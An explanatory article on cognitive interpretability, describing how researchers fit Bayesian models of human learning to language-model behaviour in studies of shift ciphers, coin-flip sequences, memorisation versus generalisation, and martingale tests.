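# Cognitive interpretability: explaining neural network behaviour with Bayesian models of human learning and communication

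## What is cognitive interpretability?

Cognitive interpretability is a way of explaining a neural network's behaviour by studying the network roughly as a psychologist studies a person. A researcher varies the network's inputs, records its outputs, and looks for a cognitive model that accounts for the pattern. A cognitive model is a mathematical account of how a mind turns information into judgements or actions, with parameters that the researcher can estimate from behaviour. Psychologists first built these models for human learning and communication. The networks studied are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The method does not use their internal activations, which are the numbers a network computes between input and output.

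The name comes from Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*. They placed the approach between two established ones. Benchmarks score a network on a fixed set of questions, which shows how often it succeeds but little about why. Mechanistic interpretability traces a network's circuits, which are groups of units that together carry out some computation. Bigelow and colleagues wanted to identify, using only prompts and responses, the "latent concepts" behind a language model's output, meaning the rules or patterns that the output follows.

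Cognitive interpretability is appealing partly for practical reasons. Companies keep the weights and training data of many leading systems private, so outsiders can often study only the systems' behaviour, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. Researchers with access can analyse a model's circuits, but *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting explanations so far as partial, and as covering processes simpler than the high-level abilities that most people want explained.

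Cognitive interpretability uses psychology's formal accounts of how people arrive at answers, and for that purpose a pattern of errors is often more useful than a total score. This differs from giving a language model a psychological test, which produces a score much as a benchmark does. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the SAT, for example, and other researchers have tried language models on laboratory tests of analogical reasoning. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* that tests designed for people tend to pick out what language models share with people and miss the weaknesses peculiar to the models.

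The term has since come to be used more widely and more loosely. CogInterp, a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2025, focused on cognitive interpretability and defined its goal as describing the cognitive processes that lie between behavioural evaluation and mechanistic interpretability. This definition allows work on a network's internals, which the 2023 definition left out. CogInterp's *Call for Papers* listed fitting cognitive models to network behaviour as within scope, with work by Bigelow and colleagues among its examples, and said that evaluations that made no claim about underlying processes might be out of scope. CogInterp's *Accepted Papers* include one by Murthy, Zhao and colleagues on how language models trade off competing values and one by Imel and Zaslavsky on colour categories that pass from one learner to the next.

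Many studies use the 2023 method of testing a formal model of cognition against a network's inputs and outputs, but under other names. McCoy and colleagues call theirs the "teleological approach", after the Greek word for a goal, and Ku and colleagues write of "levels of analysis".

### Three levels of explanation

Much of this work builds on a framework that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 for understanding an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would look like. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure that reaches or approximates that solution, and the representations it works on. The implementation level concerns the physical parts, such as neurons in a brain or weights and units in a network.

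One of Marr's own examples was a cash register. Shoppers expect the same total whatever order the cashier rings up their goods, because the order of addition doesn't affect the sum. A register can add with gears or with a chip, and arithmetic explains the total in both cases. Taking the register apart would show how it does the arithmetic, which is compatible with explaining the total by arithmetic.

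Ku and colleagues, including the Princeton psychologist Thomas Griffiths, apply this reasoning to neural networks. A Bayesian model describes how an ideal reasoner would revise its beliefs given evidence, so it belongs at the computational level, while circuits and weights belong at the implementation level. On this argument, Bayesian and neural-network accounts of the same behaviour can both be true, as long as the network's machinery produces something close to the Bayesian answers. It also follows that a good Bayesian fit does not identify the procedure the network uses, since very different procedures can give the same answers.

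Ku and colleagues hold that a Bayesian model can be useful even if the system only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, because each departure from the ideal shows what the lower levels of analysis need to explain. Taken far enough, this reasoning would let researchers keep a Bayesian model whatever the results. They can guard against this by comparing it with other models of the same behaviour and using it to predict something that nobody has yet measured.

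### How a language model produces an answer

Developers train a language model mainly on next-token prediction, also known as autoregression. A token is a word or part of a word. Given the start of a text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "I wrote a", for example, it should give a high probability to "letter" or "book" and a low one to "waffle". Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write a reply, the software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

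A setting called the sampling temperature controls how the software picks each token. At temperature 1, it draws each token in proportion to its probability. Lower temperatures make the most likely token even more likely, and at 0 the software always picks it. If "letter" has a probability of 60% and "book" 40%, a temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to about 69% and 31%. McCoy and colleagues worked at temperature 0, which shows a language model's top answer but nothing about the runner-up, while Bigelow and colleagues generated text at temperature 1 because they needed to see the spread of answers.

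After training the weights stay fixed, but behaviour still changes with the prompt. A language model that gets three English words in its prompt, each with its French translation, and then a fourth English word alone will usually supply the French. Researchers call this in-context learning: a change in behaviour that comes from material in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Bigelow and colleagues treat it as inference about hypotheses. Write x for the prompt, y for whatever comes next, and h for a hypothesis about what is producing the text. Then

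p(y | x) = Σ p(y | h) p(h | x)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Each hypothesis makes its own prediction about y, and each prediction counts in proportion to how probable the hypothesis is, given the prompt. The result is the predictive distribution, the probabilities that a learner gives to the next observation after what it has seen so far.

The term p(h | x) comes from Bayes's rule, which for a hypothesis h and data d reads

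P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(h | d) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the data. P(d) only rescales the posteriors so that they add up to 1.

A shift cipher can serve as a worked example. It moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns CAT into FDW. Suppose a coded message says that some names "were chanted for security reasons". Changing one letter, to make "chanted" into "changed", gives a much more ordinary English sentence. This example uses invented priors of 0.99 for "changed" and 0.01 for "chanted", and ignores all other readings.

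A decoder that applies the cipher perfectly gives the coded text a likelihood of 1 under "chanted" and 0 under "changed", so the posterior for "chanted" is 100% regardless of the prior. If the decoder is slightly unreliable, the likelihoods might be 0.90 and 0.05. Multiplying by the priors then gives 0.009 for "chanted" and 0.0495 for "changed", and dividing each by their sum gives posteriors of about 15% and 85%. The decoder chooses the wrong sentence even though the evidence favours the right one by eighteen to one. If the two sentences had been equally common, the same evidence would have given the right one a posterior of about 95%.

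### The shift-cipher study

McCoy and colleagues built their study on this reasoning. Decoding a shift cipher is deterministic, so each coded message has one correct answer, which a simple procedure finds however odd it is. But a language model's grasp of the cipher is unlikely to be perfect, and when the likelihood leaves some uncertainty, the prior influences the answer. For a system trained on text, the prior is roughly how probable the answer would be as a piece of text. The model's accuracy should therefore fall as the correct answer becomes less probable. A person who can decode one message with pencil and paper should decode improbable messages as accurately as probable ones.

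To test this, the researchers needed sentences that differed in probability but were otherwise as similar as possible. They took ordinary sentences from a news site ("Are they now building a bridge of their own?"), had another language model swap some words for unlikely ones of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and then shuffled the result into nonsense. On the most common cipher, rot-13, which shifts letters by 13 places, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a high-probability sentence and 13% when it was a low-probability one. The same difference appeared in other tasks with a single right answer. All the GPT-4 figures below are for the 2023 generation of the model. The last row comes from a later test.

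| Task | System | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | GPT-4 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | GPT-4 | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | GPT-4 | 83% | 2% |
| Counting letters (30 against 29) | GPT-4 | 97% | 17% |
| Decoding shift ciphers | o1-preview (September 2024) | 92% | 47% |

The 2024 version of the study covered five language models, adding Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The effect was statistically significant for every model on all five tasks that tested output probability, except for Gemini on ciphers, where it scored zero throughout, and Claude 3 on acronyms.

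The models' errors are stronger evidence of a prior than their difficulty with shuffled nonsense, which might have other causes. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each of a set of ordinary sentences, so that the sentence stayed grammatical but became improbable, and then encoded the result. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decoded it as the ordinary sentence more often than as the correct one. The "chanted" sentence is from this experiment, and GPT-4 did answer "changed".

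The same analysis predicts that a language model should rely more on its prior in rare tasks, such as decoding an uncommon cipher, because it has seen few examples of them and its likelihoods should be vaguer. In a large collection of web text, the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on those three and under 3% on every other shift, although a shift of 12 is no more complicated than a shift of 13. Its wrong answers were sometimes famous quotations. It decoded one message about a doctor of humanities as Hamlet's "To be or not to be". A decoder with no usable evidence relies on its prior, which gives well-known lines a high probability. Claude 3 matched the prediction less closely. It did well on some rare shifts, which suggests a more general way of decoding, though it still did best at 13.

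The probability of the input mattered much less, as McCoy and colleagues had predicted, because a language model can often handle an unfamiliar input by analogy with familiar ones. The exception was a task that asked for the birthdays of public figures, which a model can't work out by analogy and can give reliably only if they appeared in its training data.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, the first version of the study, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) stated that they did not take language models to compute a prior and a likelihood. They claimed, at Marr's computational level, that the models' behaviour should look like that of a system that did. They derived the direction of each effect from Bayes's rule without estimating a prior for each language model, so this is a lighter use of a Bayesian model than a full fit. They also conceded that any system that models the statistics of text would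 probably favour probable outputs. The results are good evidence that text statistics affect performance on tasks where they should not matter, and weaker evidence that next-token training in particular is the cause.

Reasoning models gave the idea a harder test because they are not trained only to predict the next token. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through a problem in steps before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested the preview version on a subset of the same tasks. It did far better than the older systems on many of them, but its cipher accuracy still ranged from 47% on the least probable answers to 92% on the most probable. It also tended to use more "thinking tokens", the hidden steps of its reasoning, on the improbable answers.

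The gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared, possibly because o1 was close to perfect on both. When the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by asking o1 to sort words that all began with the letter i, it did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. Some differences were clear in token counts but not in accuracy. o1 scored 100% when forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9% when forming them from second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second task.

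McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations. Generating the reasoning text may itself be biased towards probable words, an effect that Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) studied in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* by having language models decode single words. Or a reasoning model may be biased towards lines of reasoning that end in a plausible-looking answer. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports behaviour in another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, that fits the second explanation fairly well. R1 solved a decoding task, but its reasoning text repeatedly expressed doubt about the answer because the output "does not make sense in English". On an encoding task with a shift of 3, it produced correct intermediate steps and then a wrong final answer. Newer systems have replaced both o1-preview and R1, so these accuracies are out of date,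 but the direction of the effect persisted through the change in training.

### From one study to a method

Most studies of this kind start with a task for which psychologists already have a formal model, which limits what they can study. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) acknowledges that cognitive models are often designed for one domain and do not easily extend to open-ended conversation.

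The researcher then varies the one feature of the prompt that the cognitive model predicts should matter, keeps the rest as constant as possible, and records either the language model's choices or, where the developer provides them, the probabilities it gives to each option. Probabilities carry more information. If only choices are available, the researcher has to estimate the probabilities by sampling the same prompt many times at a temperature above 0.

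Fitting means finding the parameter values that make the recorded behaviour most likely under the cognitive model. In the cipher example, a single parameter might represent how reliably the decoder reads its letters, and its fitted value would best reproduce the observed mix of right answers and "regularised" ones. A close fit means little until researchers have tested a rival explanation on the same data, and a fit can mislead in other ways too. McCoy and colleagues made a simple comparison of two explanations for errors in word counting. Longer lists might be harder just because they are longer, or because some numbers are rarer in text. GPT-4's accuracy had a correlation of 0.84 with the frequency of the number and 0.70 with its size, and for Claude 3 the figures were 0.85 and 0.66. Frequency had the stronger correlation for every language model except Llama 3. The last step is to predict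 behaviour that was not used in the fitting, as the o1 test did for the cipher study.

Cognitive interpretability mainly uses three families of cognitive model. Bayesian models of concept learning describe a learner that weighs many possible rules and shifts its belief among them as examples arrive. Bigelow and colleagues used this approach to analyse how language models continue sequences of coin flips. In iterated learning, each learner learns from data that the previous learner produced. Ku and colleagues describe its use to elicit the priors that language models bring to a question. The Rational Speech Act model describes speakers and listeners who choose and interpret words by reasoning about each other. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* fits speaker models of this type to chatbots to estimate how much weight their replies give to competing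 goals.

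## How does a language model learn a pattern from its prompt?

Bigelow and colleagues studied in-context learning with coin flips. A sequence of flips has no single correct continuation, so measuring accuracy would be of little use, but psychologists have long studied how people produce and recognise random sequences. Most people think TTHTHHTH looks more random than HTTTTTTT, although a fair coin produces each with a probability of 1 in 256. Psychologists call this perception subjective randomness. Part of it is the gambler's fallacy, the expectation that a streak is about to end, which makes long runs look less random than frequent alternation. Researchers have documented the fallacy in casinos and in judges' decisions, according to *CogBias* (2026).

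The formal account that Bigelow and colleagues used comes from Griffiths and another psychologist, Joshua Tenenbaum. It scores a sequence x by comparing two explanations of it:

randomness(x) = log₂ P(x | random) − log₂ P(x | non-random)

A fair coin produces any particular sequence of n flips with probability 2^−n. The probability under the non-random explanation is 2^−K, the prior of the shortest computer program that prints the sequence, where K is that program's length in bits. Shorter programs are therefore more probable, and the score is K − n. Suppose 30 flips alternate between heads and tails, and the shortest program that prints them needs 10 bits (an invented figure). The score is then −20, which favours the non-random explanation by about a million to one. An irregular sequence has no program much shorter than itself, so its score is close to zero. No general method can compute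 K, so the researchers considered only a few simple kinds of source, such as weighted coins, repeating patterns and a model with a short memory.

### Producing random flips

In the generation task, Bigelow and colleagues asked GPT models to flip a weighted coin with a stated probability of tails. They used 13 probabilities between 5% and 95%, collected 200 sequences at each, and kept the first 50 flips of every sequence. The prompt asked for 1,000 flips because the models sometimes stopped early when it asked for 50.

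Most of the analysis concerns text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI had withdrawn by January 2024. Its share of tails roughly followed the stated probability, but its sequences varied less than a real coin's would. Their longest runs were also too short, as the gambler's fallacy predicts. GPT-4 followed the stated probability more closely and showed a weaker form of the fallacy. The chat version of GPT-3.5 showed no clear sign of the fallacy, and most of its sequences ended up repeating "Tails" when the stated probability of tails was above 50%. Older GPT models did not follow the stated probability.

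The newer models mostly alternated between heads and tails at exactly 50%, but not at 49% or 51%. Calling the coin "fair" or "unweighted" made no difference. A study that used only fair coins would have missed most of the random-looking behaviour.

To explain the short runs, the researchers adapted a theory by the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren, who trace the gambler's fallacy to people's limited short-term memory. The resulting window model uses only the last five flips and corrects for them:

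P(tails) = 2p − (share of tails in the last five flips)

Here p is the intended probability of tails, and results below 0 are set to 0 and those above 1 are set to 1. With p at 0.5 and three tails in the last five flips, the next flip is tails with probability 0.4. After five tails in a row the probability is 0, so the window model cannot produce a run of six. A fair coin produces one in slightly more than half of all 50-flip sequences. The window model matched text-davinci-003 better than a coin with the same average did, but it only partly explained the biases.

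A language model could also produce random-looking flips by copying stretches of its training data. Bigelow and colleagues therefore counted how often shorter stretches recurred across the outputs. Text-davinci-003 repeated some stretches of 20 flips more often than the window model would, which a five-flip memory cannot explain. But it also produced thousands of different stretches, and most of them appeared rarely. The researchers then compressed the sequences with gzip, a file-compression program. The GPT models' sequences mostly compressed further than a real coin's, which is another sign of repeated material. They concluded that text-davinci-003 combined memorised stretches with a rule that it applied flip by flip. They could not search OpenAI's training data, so their evidence against pure copying is indirect.

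Newer systems are not reliably random either. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, when asked for a single coin toss, several systems chose heads and tails almost equally often in one language but heavily favoured one side in another. Most also favoured 3, 7, −3 and −7 when asked for a random whole number from −10 to 10. Single tosses can't show whether newer systems still commit the gambler's fallacy, because the fallacy concerns what follows a streak.

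### Judging whether a sequence is random

In the judgement task, the prompt contained a sequence of flips and asked whether a random process or a non-random algorithm had produced it. Bigelow and colleagues recorded the probability of the answer "Random" as a sequence that repeated one pattern grew longer. On nine short patterns, text-davinci-003 at first gave "Random" a high probability, then abruptly switched to a high probability of "Non", the first part of "Non-random". The sequence length at which it switched differed between patterns. Patterns of 8 to 12 flips produced less tidy curves.

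Length alone doesn't explain the switch. For 20 sequences from a simulated fair coin, the average probability of "Random" levelled off at around 0.6 as the sequences grew.

A similar change appeared when the GPT models had to continue a pattern. After enough repetitions of heads-tails-tails, a later GPT-3.5 model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, stopped producing random-looking flips and followed the pattern almost perfectly. On longer patterns, text-davinci-003's predictions changed more smoothly and did not become certain. The researchers measured the total probability of the three six-flip continuations, out of 64 possible, that fitted the pattern. This measure can make learning look more sudden than it is. If the probability of each correct flip rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.95, the probability of six correct flips rises from 0.02 to 0.26 and then to 0.74.

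A language model might also repeat a pattern simply because the nearby text is repetitive. This was a serious possibility, since the results were similar even when the prompt described the coin as fair. Bigelow and colleagues tested it by adding long strings of alternating flips after ten multiple-choice exam questions. On most questions, text-davinci-003 still gave a high probability to answering with A, B, C or D, even after hundreds of tokens of flips, so the repetition had not simply overridden the instructions. But unlike the coin prompts, the exam prompts called for something other than another flip, so copying could still explain some of the pattern-following. The judgement task is better evidence of learning, because its correct answer is not another flip.

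The researchers repeated the experiments on 13 open models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Tulu 2 families. In the generation task, the models with more than 50 billion parameters gave results similar to GPT-3.5's. In the judgement task, only tulu-2-dpo-70b made the sharp switch. Like text-davinci-003, it had been given extra training that favours preferred answers, and the version of the same size without that training had a much flatter curve. Bigelow and colleagues suggested that size and this kind of training together produce the ability to select hypotheses. The extra training may instead make a model's answers more confident, which would turn a gradual change into an abrupt one.

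### Does a sharp switch mean model selection?

Bigelow and colleagues took the sharp switches as support for model selection, in which a learner always predicts with its most probable hypothesis. Its predictions change suddenly when a new hypothesis becomes more probable than the old one. The researchers expected model averaging to produce a gradual change, because every hypothesis keeps some weight.

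But averaging produces S-shaped curves too. Suppose the prior odds of a repeating pattern against a fair coin are 1 to 1,024, roughly what a ten-bit program would get. Each flip that fits the pattern has probability 1 under the pattern and one half under the coin, so it doubles the odds in the pattern's favour.

| Flips that fit the pattern | Weight on the pattern: averaging | Soft selection (τ = 3) | Selection |
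|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |
| 11 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 13 | 0.89 | 0.998 | 1 |

Under averaging, the weight on the pattern stays near 0 for several flips, rises quickly, and then levels off near 1. The toy example that Bigelow and colleagues used to contrast the two accounts lacks the flat start because they set the priors at 0.25 and 0.75, so the averaging curve begins at 0.25.

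The width of the switch is more informative than its shape. Averaging takes six flips to move from 0.11 to 0.89, while pure selection jumps at the tie. A different prior would move the switch earlier or later without changing its width. The language models' curves were smooth, so the researchers added a compromise, soft selection, which raises each posterior to a power τ and rescales before averaging. When τ is 1, this is ordinary averaging, and when τ is very large, it is selection. A τ of 3 reduces the six flips to two. The researchers drew this curve for the toy example but did not estimate τ for any language model, so the case for selection rests on how steep the measured curves look.

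Even a good estimate of τ would depend on the hypotheses the researcher assumed. The generation task suggests that GPT-3.5's "random" is not a fair coin. Suppose its random hypothesis gives another tails only a 25% chance during a streak of tails. Each extra tails then multiplies the odds of an all-tails pattern by four, and plain averaging completes the same switch in three flips. A pattern hypothesis that allows for occasional errors would have the opposite effect, because each flip that fits the pattern would raise its odds by less. A steep curve could therefore come from selection, or from averaging over hypotheses that differ more sharply than a pattern and a fair coin.

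The results for text-ada-001, OpenAI's smallest available GPT model, are another reason for caution. Its curves were also S-shaped, although its probability of "Random" peaked near 0.5. It switched at about 50 flips on every pattern. To switch that late with one bit of evidence per flip, an averaging learner would need prior odds of 1 to 2^50, about one to a quadrillion, for every pattern. It seems more likely that text-ada-001 was responding to the prompt's length.

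Averaging over hypotheses can switch from favouring one to favouring another almost at once when an observation carries far more evidence than a coin flip. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on tasks whose Bayesian answers can be calculated exactly. In one task, a hidden rule linked each of 16 inputs to a different output. The rule was equally likely to be a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps around at 16, or a random draw from all of the roughly 20 trillion one-to-one rules. After one example, the posterior for a rotation is 0.5. A second example that fits a rotation raises it to 0.94, because that output is certain under a rotation but has only a 1 in 15 chance under an arbitrary rule. A third raises it to 0.995. Dalal and colleagues call this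 model selection because the learner has to infer which class of rule applies, but their exact answers average over both classes.

The transformers could learn to produce these averages. On rules that undo themselves when applied twice, the uncertainty in a network's predictions was within about 0.01 bits of the exact value. On rotations, the error was 0.12 bits with ordinary numbers as inputs. When the researchers relabelled the numbers in every sequence and supplied a key to their order, the network failed, and making it 112 times larger did not help. An exact Bayesian reasoner would do equally well with any labels, so even these networks had learned something narrower than general Bayesian inference.

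The training in this study favoured the Bayesian average directly, so the results show what transformers can learn. Ordinary language models' answers moved in the Bayesian direction but were around 55 times less accurate. Dalal and colleagues treat that figure as rough because they had only limited access to those models' probabilities.

Averaging can also explain a preference for simple patterns. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) studies transformers trained on Markov chains, sequences in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of previous symbols, called the chain's order. A high-order chain can reproduce any lower-order chain, yet the transformers favoured the lowest order that explained the prompt. Bayes's rule gives the same preference because a high-order chain spreads its probability over many more possible sequences. With two symbols, a first-order chain has 2 possible contexts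 for the next symbol and a third-order chain has 8. If a higher-order chain did produce the data, its posterior probability approaches 1 as the prompt gets longer.

Switches like these are therefore compatible with either kind of Bayesian learning. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) uses biased coins to test whether a language model's probabilities also change by the right amount.

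### When does a network memorise and when does it generalise?

The coin-flip analysis takes a language model's hypotheses and priors as given, but training must have produced them. Rational analysis, introduced by the psychologist John Anderson, explains behaviour as a good adaptation to an environment, given the learner's goals and limits. For a neural network, the environment is its training data.

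The essay *How cognitive science can contribute to AI* describes work by Stephanie Chan on two features of natural language. Many words are rare, and a word that has appeared once in a document is likely to appear there again. A network can't easily memorise every rare item, but it can often learn about one from the surrounding text. Chan trained networks on artificial data with and without these two features, and found that they were enough to make in-context learning appear.

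In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of reasoning into a quantitative model. Unlike in the coin-flip study, which Lubana also worked on, the switches here happen during training, as the network's weights change. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the same ideas might explain switches within a prompt, but leave that to future work. Their model uses only the networks' outputs, so it is cognitive interpretability in the original sense, though they call it rational analysis.

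They trained small transformers from scratch on three kinds of problem: estimating the contents of urns, fitting straight-line relationships with several variables, and classifying items. In the urn version, each training sequence consists of coloured balls drawn from one of D urns, with D between 4 and 4,096. A network can predict the next ball in two ways. The memorising strategy stores the contents of every training urn, estimates how likely each urn is to have produced the current sequence, and averages their contents using those probabilities as weights. The generalising strategy uses only the colour counts in the current sequence, adding one to each so that no colour gets a probability of zero. If 3 of 12 balls are red and there are eight possible colours, it gives red a probability of 4/20, or 20%. Memorising is more accurate than generalising on the training urns but less accurate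 on new ones.

The networks mostly behaved like one strategy or the other. They memorised when there were few urns and generalised when there were many. In between, they often generalised at first and memorised later, an effect known as transient generalisation. It is not obvious why a network would generalise first, because memorising gives the better score in training.

The explanation that Wurgaft and colleagues propose is a trade-off between fit and complexity. They write the odds of memorising (M) against generalising (G) as

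log [P(M) / P(G)] = γ × N^(1 − α) × ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much better memorising predicts the training sequences on average. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two strategies, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data that each one needs and taking the smallest file. The other three quantities are fitted. α describes how quickly the returns from extra training diminish, β describes how strongly complexity counts, and γ sets the scale. The network's predicted output is the average of the two strategies' predictions, weighted by these odds.

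Early in training N is small, so the complexity term outweighs the fit term and the model uses the simpler, generalising strategy. The fit term grows with training, and eventually the model switches to memorising. Having more urns delays the switch because memorising them requires a larger table.

For each set-up, the researchers fitted the three parameters on 80% of the combinations of training length and number of tasks and kept the rest for testing. With only three parameters, the predictions were very close to the networks' outputs across 72 variations in network size, sequence length and problem size. On average, R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.97 for the straight-line problem, rank correlation was 0.97 for urns, and agreement was 0.92 for classification. The results also show that a learner can average throughout and still change quickly, because near the crossover a small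 change in training or in the number of tasks shifts the weights a lot.

The formula makes a less obvious prediction as well. Setting the log odds to zero gives the moment of the switch:

N* = [complexity term / (γ × ΔL)]^(1 / (1 − α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the training needed, even with no change in ΔL. The time to memorise should therefore grow faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on urns, in runs of up to 10 million training steps, and found the predicted pattern, though the last two switches came later than the formula predicted. Wider networks also memorised more, but this is weaker support, because they fitted β again for each width and the fitted value accounted for the change.

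Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge several limits to this approach. They chose the two strategies in advance and modelled behaviour only on tasks from the training set. They also left out the very beginning of training, when neither strategy describes the network well. Compressed file size is only a rough measure of how complex a strategy is for a transformer, and the formula does not explain how a network stores or combines the two strategies.

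In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) did look inside their networks, and they explain similar switches differently (Reddy was also one of Wurgaft's co-authors). They trained two-layer transformers on K different Markov chains and found two thresholds for K. Below the lower one, the part of the network that memorises chains develops before the part that generalises, so the network never generalises to new chains. Between the thresholds, it generalises for a time and then memorises. Above the upper one, they propose, it never memorises, because it lacks the capacity to store and retrieve so many chains.

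The two accounts disagree about what happens when the number of tasks, K, is very large. The formula from Wurgaft and colleagues implies that memorising should eventually replace generalising, and that the wait becomes infinite only if the two strategies end up making nearly the same predictions. Gibson and colleagues expect a definite limit on the number of tasks a network can memorise, which depends on the network's capacity. In their experiments, the generalising period grew roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)² as K approached the upper threshold K₂. Both accounts predict very long waits, so a network that is still generalising when training stops fits either one. A better test would be to measure how the wait grows just below the proposed limit in networks of several sizes.

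## Do language models follow Bayes's rule?

The accounts of coin flips and urns both describe a network's behaviour in terms of posteriors, but calling a language model Bayesian can mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that its answers on some task resemble those of a Bayesian learner with a reasonable prior. A stronger claim is that the model is coherent, meaning that its probabilities agree with one another, and change consistently, across questions and tasks. The strongest is that the network computes a posterior, which requires it to represent the hypotheses and their probabilities internally. A system could match Bayes's rule on coin flips and violate it elsewhere, or match it everywhere without computing a posterior, so evidence for a weaker claim doesn't establish a stronger one.

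### Why predicting text might lead to Bayesian inference

The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits the first Bayesian account of in-context learning to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), by Xie, Liang and colleagues. Their theory assumes that each document has a hidden topic, or "concept". A Wikipedia biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A network predicts the rest of a document better if it infers from the opening what kind of document it is, so next-token training indirectly rewards that inference.

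Suppose a prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". The ideal prediction is again an average over hypotheses, here the possible concepts. Each name paired with a nationality makes the biography concept more probable, until that concept has nearly all the weight and the network predicts "Polish".

Prompts jump abruptly between examples, whereas a biography wouldn't go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the prediction still approaches the best possible one, as long as each example carries more information about its concept than the jumps take away. Longer examples help because they contain more ordinary text for each jump.

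The proof relies on strong assumptions. The training documents must come from a mixture of concepts, each a hidden Markov model (a process that moves between unseen states and produces a token from each). The prompt's concept must be among those in training, and the separators between examples must not strongly favour one concept. The network must also have learned the training distribution exactly. Nobody has shown that web text meets these conditions, and no real network learns its training distribution exactly. The theory therefore shows how next-token prediction could produce Bayesian in-context learning, but not whether it does so in a commercial language model.

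Xie and colleagues tested the theory on small networks, using artificial documents built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training data had only one concept, or when tokens followed each other at random. It also failed on prompts built from five new concepts, so these networks recognised familiar tasks but could not learn new ones.

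Two other results fit the theory less well. With a 100-token vocabulary, a 16-layer transformer predicted text no better than a 12-layer one but answered 89% of prompts correctly, compared with 85% for the smaller model. A theory about training data alone can't explain that difference. Reordering the same four examples also changed a small transformer's accuracy by 10–40%.

### The martingale test

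Statisticians call data exchangeable when their order should make no difference, as with flips of one coin or patients in a clinical trial. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models have the martingale property, which any Bayesian treatment of exchangeable data must have. Under this property, a learner's forecast for the next observation must equal the average of the forecasts it would make for the following one after imagining each possible result, weighted by how probable each result is.

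Take a learner with a uniform prior, which treats every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and show it 3 heads in 4 flips. Its forecast for heads is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 2/3. If it imagines another head, the forecast rises to 5/7, and if it imagines a tail, it falls to 4/7. Weighting these by 2/3 and 1/3 gives

2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 14/21 = 2/3

which is the original forecast. An imagined flip contains no new information, so on average it should change nothing.

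Falck and colleagues illustrate the practical risk with a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial. The company generates the other 50 results with a language model and uses the completed data to decide whether to continue the trial. If the model's forecasts drift as generated results are added to its input, the decision depends partly on how many results it has generated. Falck and colleagues call this drift "introspective hallucination".

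The researchers gave language models a set of observations and had them generate many possible continuations. They then checked whether averages over these continuations fell within the range that a Bayesian reference model produced under the same procedure. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some cases, GPT-4.

| Data in the prompt | Length of continuation | Result |
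|---|---|---|
| 50 two-way outcomes, like coin flips | 25 | Most models passed; GPT-4 failed in two of three settings |
| 50 two-way outcomes | 100 | Failures were more common |
| 100 numbers from a bell curve | 50 | All models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| 80 patients, with a symptom and a diagnosis | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed |

GPT-3.5 also differed from the reference on the bell curve under other settings. A Bayesian's uncertainty should roughly halve when the data quadruple. Uncertainty fell too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while the larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to this rate.

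Long continuations are a harsh test. If a language model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, about 22% of 25-step continuations will contain at least one slip, compared with 63% of 100-step ones. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mostly on the shorter continuations and removed outliers. For the same reason, the failures on numbers and patients are more informative than those on 100 flips.

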